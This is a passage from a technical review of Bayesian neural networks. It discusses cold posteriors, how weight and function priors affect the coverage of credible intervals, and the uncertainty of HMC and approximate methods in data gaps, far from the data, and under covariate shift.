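$$\log p(\hat y) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} (\alpha - 1)\max(\log \hat y_k,\, v) + \text{const}$$

The density is now bounded, so with a Gaussian prior on the weights it gives a valid posterior. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering $\alpha$ raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the result of a cold posterior.

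Sampling this posterior is difficult. From random starting weights, the sampler worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.8; at lower values, accuracy fell to 10%, the chance level. The prior favors certainty about any class, so a network that starts out favoring a wrong class can become more confident in it. Marek and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly. That works in practice, but the result then depends on the starting point, which is a drawback for a method justified by sampling a proper posterior.

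DirClip also rewards small probabilities rather than high confidence itself. For three classes and $\alpha = 0.01$, its density is about 300 times higher for a prediction split evenly between two classes, with almost nothing on the third, than for one with 99% on a single class. Marek and colleagues report poor test log-likelihood when they averaged only a few draws.

The confidence prior, which they propose next, rewards the largest predicted probability directly:

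$$p(\hat y) \propto \big(\max_k \hat y_k\big)^{1/T - 1}$$

If the most probable class is the correct one, multiplying this factor by the ordinary likelihood gives $\hat y_y^{1/T}$, where $y$ is the observed label, which is the cold likelihood. When the network is wrong, the product differs from the cold likelihood. With two classes and $T = 0.1$, the product is 1 when the correct class has probability 1 and falls to 0.001 at probability 0.5. It then rises to a second peak of 0.039 at probability 0.1, where the network is confidently wrong. A chain that starts near the second peak must cross the trough to reach the first, and there is such a trough for every training image.

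Marek and colleagues conclude that the confidence prior is practically impossible to sample. Its value is theoretical, because it shows that a cold posterior approximates a legitimate Bayesian model whose prior favors confident predictions. They still recommend cooling in practice.

### Where cooling makes overconfidence worse

All these methods raise confidence, so they help only if the model was already underconfident. In the ten-class example, suppose the model has only one photograph as evidence. At $T = 0.01$, the photograph's label counts 100 times, and the model's confidence rises from 18% to 92%. That is reasonable if almost no labels in the dataset are wrong, but too high if a fifth of them are.

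For approximate methods, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) recommends choosing the temperature by experiment rather than extensively tuning simple prior families. The temperature with the best accuracy may not give the best calibration, so the analyst should check whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on held-out data that resemble the data it will be used on. A temperature tuned on filtered labels will be too cold for unfiltered ones.

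In regression, cooling a Gaussian posterior to $T = 0.25$ halves its standard deviation, and so halves the width of its intervals. Suppose 95% intervals for the function contain the true value only 86% of the time, and the errors are Gaussian. Halving the width would lower coverage to about 54%. Correcting overconfident intervals requires the opposite adjustment, such as a likelihood exponent below 1.

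## How the prior over weights affects interval width

A prior that is too narrow shortens the posterior interval and moves it away from the truth. Suppose a model has a single weight whose true value is 2. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so the true value is four standard deviations from the prior mean. After 10 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is 1.43 on average and the posterior standard deviation is 0.27. The 95% interval contains the true value only 42% of the time.

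Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, starts from the formulas behind these numbers. For a prior with standard deviation $\alpha$, and $n$ observations with average $\bar y$ and noise standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{posterior mean} = k\,\bar y, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad k = \frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

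In the example, $k = 0.25/0.35 = 0.71$. The same factor pulls the center toward zero and reduces the variance, but the pull does most of the damage. If the interval stayed where it is and had the width that a flat prior would give it, coverage would rise only to 58%. A wider prior fixes both problems:

| Prior standard deviation | Average center | Half-width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
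| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.52 | 42% |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.59 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.61 | 95% |

Coverage depends on the true value as well as the prior. If the true value were 0, the prior with standard deviation 0.5 would give 98% coverage. With the true value at 2 again, coverage under that prior rises with more data, to 88% after 100 observations and 94% after 1,000. The data eventually outweigh the prior for a single weight, but they may not for a whole function.

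### Functions, where more data can make coverage worse

Any reasonable function can be written as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with a coefficient $\theta_i$ for the $i$-th wave. In the simplest statistical model, $n$ observations amount to measuring every coefficient once with noise variance $1/n$. Let the prior for $\theta_i$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $i^{-1-2s}$. A larger $s$ means smaller high-frequency coefficients, and so smoother functions. Suppose the true function has $\theta_i^2 = i^{-1-2t}$, so that $t$ measures its smoothness. The one-weight formula then applies to each coefficient separately, with

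$$k_i = \frac{n}{n + i^{1+2s}}$$

The data determine the coefficients up to about $N = n^{1/(1+2s)}$, where $k_i$ is one half. Beyond that point the posterior is practically the prior, centered at zero. Adding up over all coefficients, the squared error that shrinkage causes is proportional to $N^{-2t}$, and the posterior variance is proportional to $N^{-2s}$. The ratio of the error to the posterior's spread therefore behaves like $N^{s-t}$. If the prior is smoother than the truth, the ratio grows as data arrive:

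| Observations | Error ÷ spread, prior smoother than truth (s = 2, t = 1) | Error ÷ spread, prior rougher than truth (s = 1, t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 0.006 |

With the smoother prior and 10,000 observations, the truth is about three times as far from the center of the 95% region as the region's edge is. The posterior mean still converges to the truth, but the region shrinks faster than the error does.

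Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, proved the general result that coverage tends to zero when the prior is smoother than the truth, while rougher priors give regions of the right order of size whose coverage tends to 100%. Coverage goes to one of these extremes because the total error is a sum over many coefficients and hardly varies between datasets, so it falls either always inside the region or always outside it. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) notes that a prior only slightly rougher than the truth can give good coverage without making the region much larger than necessary.

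When the truth is drawn from the prior, 95% regions still cover it 95% of the time on average, at every sample size. But Freedman showed that for almost every individual truth drawn from the prior, the match between the posterior and the actual error drifts as $n$ grows, and at some sample sizes it is off by an arbitrarily large amount. In practice the drift is mild. With prior variances of $1/i^2$ and a large sample, the formulas imply that coverage is between about 84% and 99% for most truths drawn from the prior, and below 50% for only about one in 600,000. The serious failures come from truths that are rougher than draws from the prior.

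### Estimating the smoothness from the data

Analysts rarely know how smooth the true function is, and a deliberately rough prior makes the estimate less accurate, so they usually estimate the smoothness instead. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2015) analyzes the method that picks the smoothness $s$ with the highest marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

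They constructed true functions, called "inconvenient truths", that this method never covers along a growing sequence of sample sizes. These functions have long runs of zero coefficients. When the sample is only large enough to estimate the coefficients up to the end of such a run, the function looks smoother than it is, so the method picks too large an $s$ and makes the region too narrow. A practical analogue would be a signal that looks smooth at a sensor's resolution but has a ripple slightly too fine for the sensor to detect.

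Coverage does hold for functions with what they call a polished tail. For some share $c > 0$ and some factor $\rho \ge 2$, the coefficients must satisfy, at every large enough $N$,

$$\theta_N^2 + \dots + \theta_{\rho N}^2 \;\ge\; c\,\big(\theta_N^2 + \theta_{N+1}^2 + \theta_{N+2}^2 + \cdots\big)$$

The credible region covers the true function with probability tending to 1 if the analyst enlarges it by a constant factor and the function's coefficients meet one condition. From any frequency onward, the next block of coefficients must contain at least a fixed share of the sum of squares of all the remaining ones. The enlarged region's size is still of the best possible order.

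Szabó and colleagues give several reasons to regard the exceptions as rare, including that a function drawn from any of these priors has a polished tail with probability 1. No method can avoid exceptions entirely, because regions that adapt to unknown smoothness cannot have both the right coverage for every function and the best possible size.

Even when the true function is an inconvenient truth, the posterior concentrates around it at close to the best possible rate. For neural networks, *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that posteriors with heavy-tailed priors on the weights reach the best possible rate. This result supports the accuracy of the predictions but does not establish that the intervals have the right coverage.

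### How far this carries over to networks

The coverage theorems above assume independent Gaussian coefficients and an exact posterior. A neural network has neither, so the theorems do not directly apply to it. *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (2022) proves coverage for a new two-step procedure that uses the data to set the prior. It also describes the reliability of Bayesian uncertainty for deep networks as poorly understood.

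Freedman points out that similar problems arise with a finite but large number of parameters, because the data outweigh the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. Few neural networks meet that condition. For example, the network that Yao and colleagues fitted to a sine curve had about 150 weights and 82 observations. A prior that favors curves smoother than the true one would produce low coverage like the coverage they measured, though one experiment is not enough to confirm that this was the cause.

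### From Gaussian weights to a distribution over functions

The analyst chooses a prior on weights, but the coverage results depend on the prior on functions. Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of $H$ units:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h(a_j x + b_j)$$

If every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0, the prior variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + H\,\mathrm{Var}(v)\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(ax+b)^2\big]$$

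With the same prior on each weight, adding units increases the prior standard deviation of the network's output. For 50 ReLU units, which output $\max(0, \cdot)$, and standard Gaussian priors on all weights and biases, that standard deviation is 5.1 at $x = 0$ and 15.8 at $x = 3$. If the outcomes range from −1 to 1, this is far more variation than the data contain. Going from 5 units to 50 multiplies the standard deviation of the units' sum by about three, which may partly explain why the intervals in Ries's experiment more than doubled in width over the same change. Dividing the prior variance of the output weights by the number of units removes the dependence on network width.

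The activation function $h$ determines how smooth the functions drawn from the prior are. As the number of units grows, the prior on functions approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With units that jump from 0 to 1, the draws are as rough as Brownian motion ($s = 1/2$). With ReLU units they are smoother ($s = 3/2$), and with tanh units they are smoother than any finite $s$. A wide tanh network therefore has a prior smoother than the true function whenever that function has a jump or a kink, which risks making the intervals too narrow. A larger standard deviation for the first-layer weights makes the functions wigglier, which delays the problem but does not remove it.

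*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* notes that the outputs of a network with Gaussian weights become progressively heavier-tailed with depth. The extreme case is a chain with one linear unit per layer, whose output is the product of its weights. A standard Gaussian weight exceeds 4 in absolute value about 0.006% of the time, while the product of two does so about 0.6% of the time. A deep network can therefore have a heavy-tailed prior on functions even if the prior on every weight is Gaussian.

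### Changing the scale of the prior

Izmailov and colleagues tested different variances for the Gaussian prior in their photograph and film-review classifiers, running one HMC chain of 40 draws for each. Very small variances hurt performance, but very large ones hardly did. HMC beat an ordinarily trained network at every variance they tried.

A possible explanation is that a large prior variance amounts to a belief that the true classifier is very confident. The network is flexible enough to fit the training data at any confidence, so the likelihood does not counteract that belief. Once the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, making the weights larger changes them little. Each draw is then overconfident, but the average over draws is not necessarily overconfident.

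The posteriors that Marek and colleagues sampled for a similar network on the same photographs had low confidence at every prior scale, even where networks drawn from the prior were very confident. This is likely because most of those confident networks are confidently wrong. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.001 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while giving it 0.5 lowers it by only 0.7. The posterior therefore puts more weight on networks that are less confident about images they can't fit.

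The two accounts differ on whether typical posterior draws are confident, and their methods may explain why. Izmailov and colleagues used full HMC without data augmentation. Marek and colleagues used a small-batch sampler, and their main comparison included augmentation, which lowers confidence. Both found that changing the Gaussian prior's variance had little effect on the sampled predictions, so doing so is unlikely to fix an underconfident image classifier.

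The result may not hold for other networks. Most layers of the ResNet in the HMC experiment feed into a normalization layer, which rescales the signals. Multiplying the weights of a layer that feeds into normalization by ten leaves the function almost unchanged, so the scale of the prior on those weights has little direct effect. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) makes the same point about layer normalization, which it uses partly to avoid choosing a prior scale. The small networks common in regression usually have no normalization, so the prior scale directly affects the function, as in the 50-unit example. Neither team varied the scale in a regression problem, where the effect on interval width could have been measured.

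### Changing the shape of the prior

A heavy-tailed prior puts more probability on very large weights than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The one-weight example shows why this could help. Replace the Gaussian prior with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails, and keep its standard deviation at 0.5. When the observed average is well away from zero, the posterior is practically a Gaussian with its full standard deviation of 0.32, shifted toward zero by

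$$\frac{\sigma^2/n}{b} = \frac{0.1}{0.354} = 0.28$$

where $b$ is the scale of the Laplace distribution. Coverage of the true value 2 rises from 42% to 85%. The shift is also the same size for any large weight, while the Gaussian prior pulls larger weights further. If the true value were 4, coverage would stay at 85% under the Laplace prior and fall below 1% under the Gaussian. For small weights the Laplace prior shrinks more. At an observed average of zero, the posterior standard deviation is 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the Gaussian.

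In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) studied the weights of ordinarily trained networks to find better priors. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them fairly well. In convolutional networks, the weights for neighboring pixels in a filter were strongly correlated. They built these features into priors and sampled the posteriors with a small-batch sampler, keeping 250 draws from each of five chains per setting. Their correlated prior gave adjacent weights in a filter a correlation of 0.37.

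In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors improved both accuracy and log-likelihood at $T = 1$ and removed the advantage of cooling. They were worse calibrated than Gaussian priors on handwritten digits rotated to test calibration. On clothing images, they were better calibrated but worse at detecting out-of-distribution images. In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse than Gaussian priors. Correlated priors helped, but mainly at low temperatures, and they made the cold posterior effect slightly stronger in ResNets. On UCI regression problems, heavy-tailed priors gave little or no benefit.

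Modeling the priors on trained weights also limits the conclusion. Trained weights reflect the data and the optimizer as well as any sensible prior belief, so such a prior uses some information twice. Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting but argue that Bayesian networks usually underfit, and that they used only the general shape of the trained weights' distribution.

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to compare three priors on the film reviews, with 80 draws from a single chain for each. The mixture prior combined two zero-mean Gaussians, one with a quarter of the other's variance.

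| Prior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The logistic prior was best on all three measures, but by margins that a second chain could easily change. They concluded that architecture matters much more than the details of the weight prior.

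In the broadest recent comparison, Cheng and colleagues tested Gaussian, Laplace, Student's t and Cauchy priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. For any one inference method, the accuracy curves of the four priors nearly coincided, even though the Cauchy prior has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. Calibration error and log-likelihood were also mostly similar across priors. Changing the inference method or temperature had a much larger effect.

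Cheng and colleagues did not use HMC, however. They used two forms of variational inference, the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around one trained network) and four methods that train a group of networks while pushing them apart. All of these stay close to good fits of the data, where the likelihood dominates. HMC also samples the large regions where the data constrain the weights weakly, so the prior can affect its intervals more. Fortuin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the prior mattered with their sampler but hardly at all when they repeated some experiments with variational inference. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's settings fixed at values tuned for accuracy rather than calibration, and they warn against concluding that priors are unimportant.

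### Priors in reinforcement learning

In image classification, a bad prior is hard to notice because there are many images per class. A reinforcement learning agent begins with almost no data and collects its own, so errors in its uncertainty affect what it learns. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. In a Bayesian version, the agent can draw one network from the posterior and, for a while, take the actions that network rates highest, a strategy called Thompson sampling. The agent may never try the best action if the posterior is too narrow, and it wastes time on actions it should have ruled out if the posterior is too wide.

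van der Vaart and colleagues found that lowering the temperature improved the agent's scores on simplified Atari games, even though they had tuned the other settings at $T = 1$. They suspected the prior and the likelihood. Weights from networks trained on 18 benchmark tasks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, as in Fortuin and colleagues' classifiers. They replaced the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation, and the agent scored better without any retuning. A prior fitted to the trained weights, with 11 parameters per layer, did better still and nearly closed the gap between $T = 1$ and a point estimate in three of the games. The games were not among the tasks they used to fit it.

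They had less success with the likelihood. The usual Gaussian noise model describes the temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's estimate for an action and the reward received plus its estimate for the next step. The shapes of the error distributions differed greatly between the 19 environments they tested, and in every environment a statistical test rejected both a Gaussian and a logistic distribution. The rejections alone mean little, because with 8,192 errors per test, a discrepancy of about one percentage point between the cumulative distributions is enough for rejection. When they gave the agent a likelihood fitted to the errors of an already trained agent, $T = 1$ beat the point estimate in three of the four games, and the agent learned nothing in the fourth. All of these agents scored well below those with only the improved prior. They think the sharply peaked likelihood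 made the problem hard to optimize.

The scores measured reward, not coverage, so their improvement does not show that the posterior's intervals became more accurate. Still, this is the clearest case in which changing only the prior on the weights reduced the need for cooling.

### Priors set on functions

An analyst often knows something about the function, such as its typical range or how fast it varies, but nothing about the weights. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts from the function. The analyst specifies a Gaussian process with the desired range and smoothness, and the method adjusts the parameters of the weight prior until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from the Gaussian process. It measures resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average,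 one would have to move draws from one distribution to turn them into draws from the other. A Markov chain sampler then draws from the posterior with the adjusted prior.

For the 50-unit ReLU network to match a Gaussian process with standard deviation 1 at $x = 0$, the standard deviation of its output weights must be reduced from 1 to 0.2 (ignoring the constant $c$). At $x = 3$ the network's standard deviation is then 3.2, while a Gaussian process with the usual stationary kernel has the same standard deviation everywhere. Shrinking the first-layer weights would reduce the mismatch but also make the functions flatter. The match is therefore a compromise, and how good it is depends on how flexible the weight prior is.

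Tran and colleagues report large, systematic performance gains over other priors and approximate methods. For interval width, the main benefit should be where data are sparse, because there a prior that allows too much variation makes intervals too wide and one that allows too little makes them too narrow. A function-space prior lets the analyst set that variation directly, but the analyst can still get it wrong. A Gaussian process that is smoother than the truth leads to the same failure as in the nonparametric theory, and estimating its smoothness from the data brings back the problem of inconvenient truths. The confidence priors for classifiers in the previous section also act on functions, but they control label noise rather than smoothness.

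### Is the Gaussian default good enough?

Sommer and Rügamer defend the independent Gaussian prior, arguing that it may usefully regularize networks with more weights than data points and that several recent sampled networks achieved state-of-the-art results with it. They add that independent random starting weights also work well in ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found no strong evidence that Gaussian priors are particularly bad, and stress that a vague prior over weights need not imply a vague prior over functions.

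By contrast, Fortuin and colleagues conclude that independent Gaussian priors are often not the best choice, though they expect no single prior to be best for every architecture and task. Marek and colleagues point out that the likelihood's influence grows with the size of the dataset, while the prior's does not. They therefore interpret Noci and colleagues' finding that cooling helped more as the training set shrank as a sign that the Gaussian prior is wrong, especially for small datasets or large models.

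Much of this disagreement arises because the studies used different problems and measures. The evidence for the Gaussian prior is mainly accuracy and log-likelihood in settings with a lot of data per weight or strong built-in structure, such as convolutions. None of these studies both varied the prior and measured the coverage of regression intervals. The closest evidence is from Yao and colleagues, who used the same standard Gaussian prior on two curves and got unnecessarily wide intervals on one and 86% coverage on the other.

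The scale of the prior probably deserves more attention than its shape when the goal is reliable intervals. Before running HMC, an analyst can check the scale by drawing networks from the prior and seeing whether the range and wiggliness of their functions are plausible for the problem. This takes almost no computation. For a small network, the analyst can also repeat the HMC run with the prior standard deviation halved and doubled. If the intervals change substantially, the data are not determining their width, and the stated 95% is only as reliable as the choice of scale. The analyst can also give the scale its own prior and sample it with the weights. This works well when the weights are of similar size, but if one weight is large and many are small, the estimated scale would still be small and the large weight would be shrunk too much. A heavy-tailed prior helps in that case.

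## Inputs unlike the training data

The likelihood compares the network with the data only at the training inputs. Everywhere else, the posterior depends on how the prior and the architecture link the function's value to its values at those inputs. Suppose the prior on functions is a Gaussian process with standard deviation $\alpha$ at every input, and the analyst has measured the function almost without noise at one input. At a second input, where the function's value has prior correlation $\rho$ with the measured one, the posterior standard deviation is

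$$\alpha\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.95 for a correlation of 0.3. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles both values. The analyst's choice of prior scale determines $\alpha$, and the architecture largely determines $\rho$. Repeating the measurement at the first input changes neither $\alpha$ nor $\rho$. Haußmann and colleagues similarly point out that more data from the original source do not remove shifts in the data source.

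### Gaps between training points

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, used HMC to study how uncertain the exact posterior is in a gap between training data. Their data formed two clusters in a plane, and their network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. They checked HMC against the exact posterior of the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows, and the two were almost indistinguishable. Both were much less certain between the clusters than at them, whereas mean-field variational inference and dropout were equally confident in both places.

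For dropout, they traced this to the form of the approximation. If the output weights $w_i$ are independent and the first layer is fixed, the variance of the network's output is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, a linear function of $x$, and $b$ is the output bias. Every term is convex in $x$, so the sum is too, and the variance between two points can never exceed the larger of the variances at the two points. Mean-field inference also allows random weights in the first layer. Foong and colleagues proved a slightly looser bound for it, which holds along certain lines, such as those through the origin. At points closer to the origin than both ends of the line, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends.

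Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters of training data, and the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1 halfway between them. Mean-field inference can reach at most 0.14 there. If the exact posterior correctly describes the errors, mean-field's 95% intervals cover the true value at most about 22% of the time. The exact posterior can be more uncertain between the clusters because its weights are correlated, so their effects can cancel at the data without canceling in the gap.

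The bound does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance function in such networks, but the usual training objective did not find these solutions. Even when they started from a distribution with a sensible variance in the gap between the clusters, training removed that variance. Both methods were often overconfident there by a factor of ten relative to the exact result. They ran HMC only for one and two hidden layers because they could not be sure that it converged in deeper networks.

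In a test on data from a ship's propulsion system, the next point measured was always the one where each model's prediction was most uncertain. The Gaussian process reached an error of 0.04 this way, compared with 0.12 when points were picked at random. The one-layer mean-field network reached 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points. Its selections missed many of the clusters, including all those closest to the center of the data. HMC was not run in this test because it would have taken too long.

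The common benchmarks miss these failures. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) argues that the standard random splits of the UCI datasets do not adequately test uncertainty in gaps in the training data. A random split usually places test points among training points. Good scores on such splits, including HMC's, are therefore weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates in gaps.

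HMC is the right reference for judging the approximations, but its intervals also depend on the prior. Foong and colleagues scaled the prior variance to the size of each layer. If they had used a standard Gaussian for every weight, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units would have had a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, and the intervals in a gap could have been too wide to be useful.

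### Far beyond the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the differences between the class outputs grow linearly with distance. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the softmax confidence of a single trained network approaches 100% along almost every such line.

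Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens when the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of single values. They analyzed two-class problems, where the network has one output $f$ and the sign of $f$ decides the class. If $f$ has mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $v(x)$, the averaged confidence is approximately

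$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Far from the data, the mean grows like $m\delta$ and the standard deviation like $s\delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance. The distance cancels, so the expression inside the sigmoid approaches $1.6\,|m|/s$. Confidence settles at 63% if $s$ is three times $|m|$, 83% if the two are equal, and 96% if $s$ is half of $|m|$. Weight uncertainty therefore keeps confidence below 100% but does not bring it down to the 50% that would be appropriate where the data are uninformative.

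A similar limit applies to HMC without any Gaussian assumption. Far enough from the training data, each draw assigns nearly all probability to one class, so the averaged confidence approaches the share of draws that predict the majority class. If 95% of the draws predict the same class, confidence stays near 95% however much farther the input moves.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the theory with a Gaussian on the last layer's weights only, fitted around a trained network. They used pairs of easily confused classes from four image datasets and, as distant inputs, random noise multiplied by 100. The table gives the average confidence:

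| Dataset (two classes) | Ordinary network, test images | Ordinary network, distant noise | Last-layer Gaussian, test images | Last-layer Gaussian, distant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

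Confidence on distant noise fell close to 50% in three of the four cases, but confidence on ordinary test images fell as well. The method doesn't change the predicted classes, and a modern network distinguishes two handwritten digits almost perfectly, so 79.4% confidence on the digit test images is probably far too low. The prior variance controls this trade-off, since a larger variance lowers confidence everywhere. Its value was chosen partly by the model's uncertainty on noise images, which favors the method in this test. With all ten digit classes, the last-layer Gaussian failed, giving 99.9% confidence on distant noise. Gaussians over all the layers did better, at 85% and 56%.

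*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the remaining overconfidence by adding a Gaussian process to the output of a trained network without changing the mean output. The variance of the process is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance $\delta$ from them. The ratio of mean to standard deviation therefore falls as $\delta/\delta^{1.5}$, and the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes. The proof assumes a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The paper does not test the method on HMC draws, although its construction does not seem to rule that out.

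In regression, the architecture determines how intervals widen beyond the data. The standard deviation of a ReLU network's output grows in proportion to distance from the data, while that of a tanh network levels off because every hidden unit saturates. If the true function keeps growing, the tanh network's intervals will eventually miss it, even with perfect sampling. The ReLU network's intervals will also miss it eventually if the function grows faster than linearly.

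### When a pattern in the inputs breaks

An input can also be unfamiliar while lying close to the training data. In MNIST, some pixels near the border are black in every training image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed how such pixels affect an exact posterior.

A unit in the first layer computes $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If $x_k = 0$ in every training example, then $w_k$ has no effect on the likelihood. With a prior that treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights $w_{-k}$, the posterior is

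$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w_{-k})\,p(w_{-k})}{p(D)} \; p(w_k)$$

The weight $w_k$ therefore keeps its prior distribution, and every HMC draw contains a new random value for it. Ordinary training with weight decay seeks the most probable weights, so it sets $w_k$ to zero.

The difference has no effect until the pixel changes. Suppose 100 border pixels go from 0 to 1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value in their MNIST experiments. Each first-layer unit then receives an extra random input with standard deviation $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, while units in the ordinarily trained network receive no extra input. Averaging over the draws does not remove the disturbance, because ReLU units are not linear. A unit whose input was 0 goes from outputting 0 to outputting 0.40 on average. If the change is large enough, each draw's predicted class no longer depends on the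 rest of the image.

The same thing happens when inputs obey any exact linear relation. Suppose two thermometers gave identical readings throughout training. The contribution of their readings to a unit is

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \tfrac12 (w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac12 (w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2)$$

The second term was always zero in training, so the data do not constrain $w_1 - w_2$. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$ are independent, so the difference keeps its prior distribution in the posterior. Weight decay instead makes the difference zero. For a general linear relation, the proof rotates the inputs so that the relation becomes a feature that is always zero. This works because a rotation does not change an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances. In convolutional networks, the relations that matter are those within the small patches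 each filter covers.

The HMC draws matched this prediction. Along directions in which the MNIST images hardly vary, the first-layer weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while ordinary training had put them near zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC much more than it hurt ordinary training. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

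Small training sets leave many such directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, HMC classified 53% of the test images correctly, compared with 66% for ordinary training. With 1,000 digits, both reached 90%.

Mean-field inference is partly protected because its independent Gaussians cannot represent a distribution that is narrow along $w_1 + w_2$ and wide along $w_1 - w_2$. This does not help with border pixels, where a single weight is unconstrained. On MNIST images with added noise, mean-field inference classified 62.5% correctly, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for ordinary training.

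### Corrupted photographs: accuracy and confidence

The first sign of the problem came from the photograph experiment, in which Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C. This dataset applies 16 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the test photographs at five intensities. The table gives accuracy, averaged over all corruptions and intensities in the last column:

| Method | Original photographs | Corrupted photographs |
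|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC had the highest accuracy on the original photographs and the lowest on the corrupted ones. Under strong pixelation, the worst case, HMC classified 44% of the images correctly and ordinary training 69%, although people can still recognize the images easily. Two more elaborate small-batch samplers agreed with HMC's choice of class slightly more often than the other methods but were less robust than stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with accuracies of 76.4% and 73.4%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the robustness of approximate Bayesian methods may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

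On corrupted MNIST images, Izmailov and colleagues found that 1,200 draws gave nearly the same accuracy as 100, so too few draws do not explain the result. Laplace and Student's t priors did not solve the problem. With a Laplace prior, a convolutional network did no better than guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

A classifier can lose accuracy without becoming overconfident. If accuracy on corrupted images and average confidence both fall to 71%, for example, the classifier is not overconfident. Weights that the training data do not constrain should lower confidence, because they differ from draw to draw and the draws will often disagree about the class.

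The measurements on the photographs are consistent with this but do not confirm it. HMC's log-likelihood was poor under most corruptions. Its calibration error was better than other methods' in some cases and worse in others, but calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In later tests with a smaller network, HMC was better than ordinary training on both measures on average. At high corruption intensities it was much worse than ensembles, and for pixelation and one kind of noise it was also worse than ordinary training.

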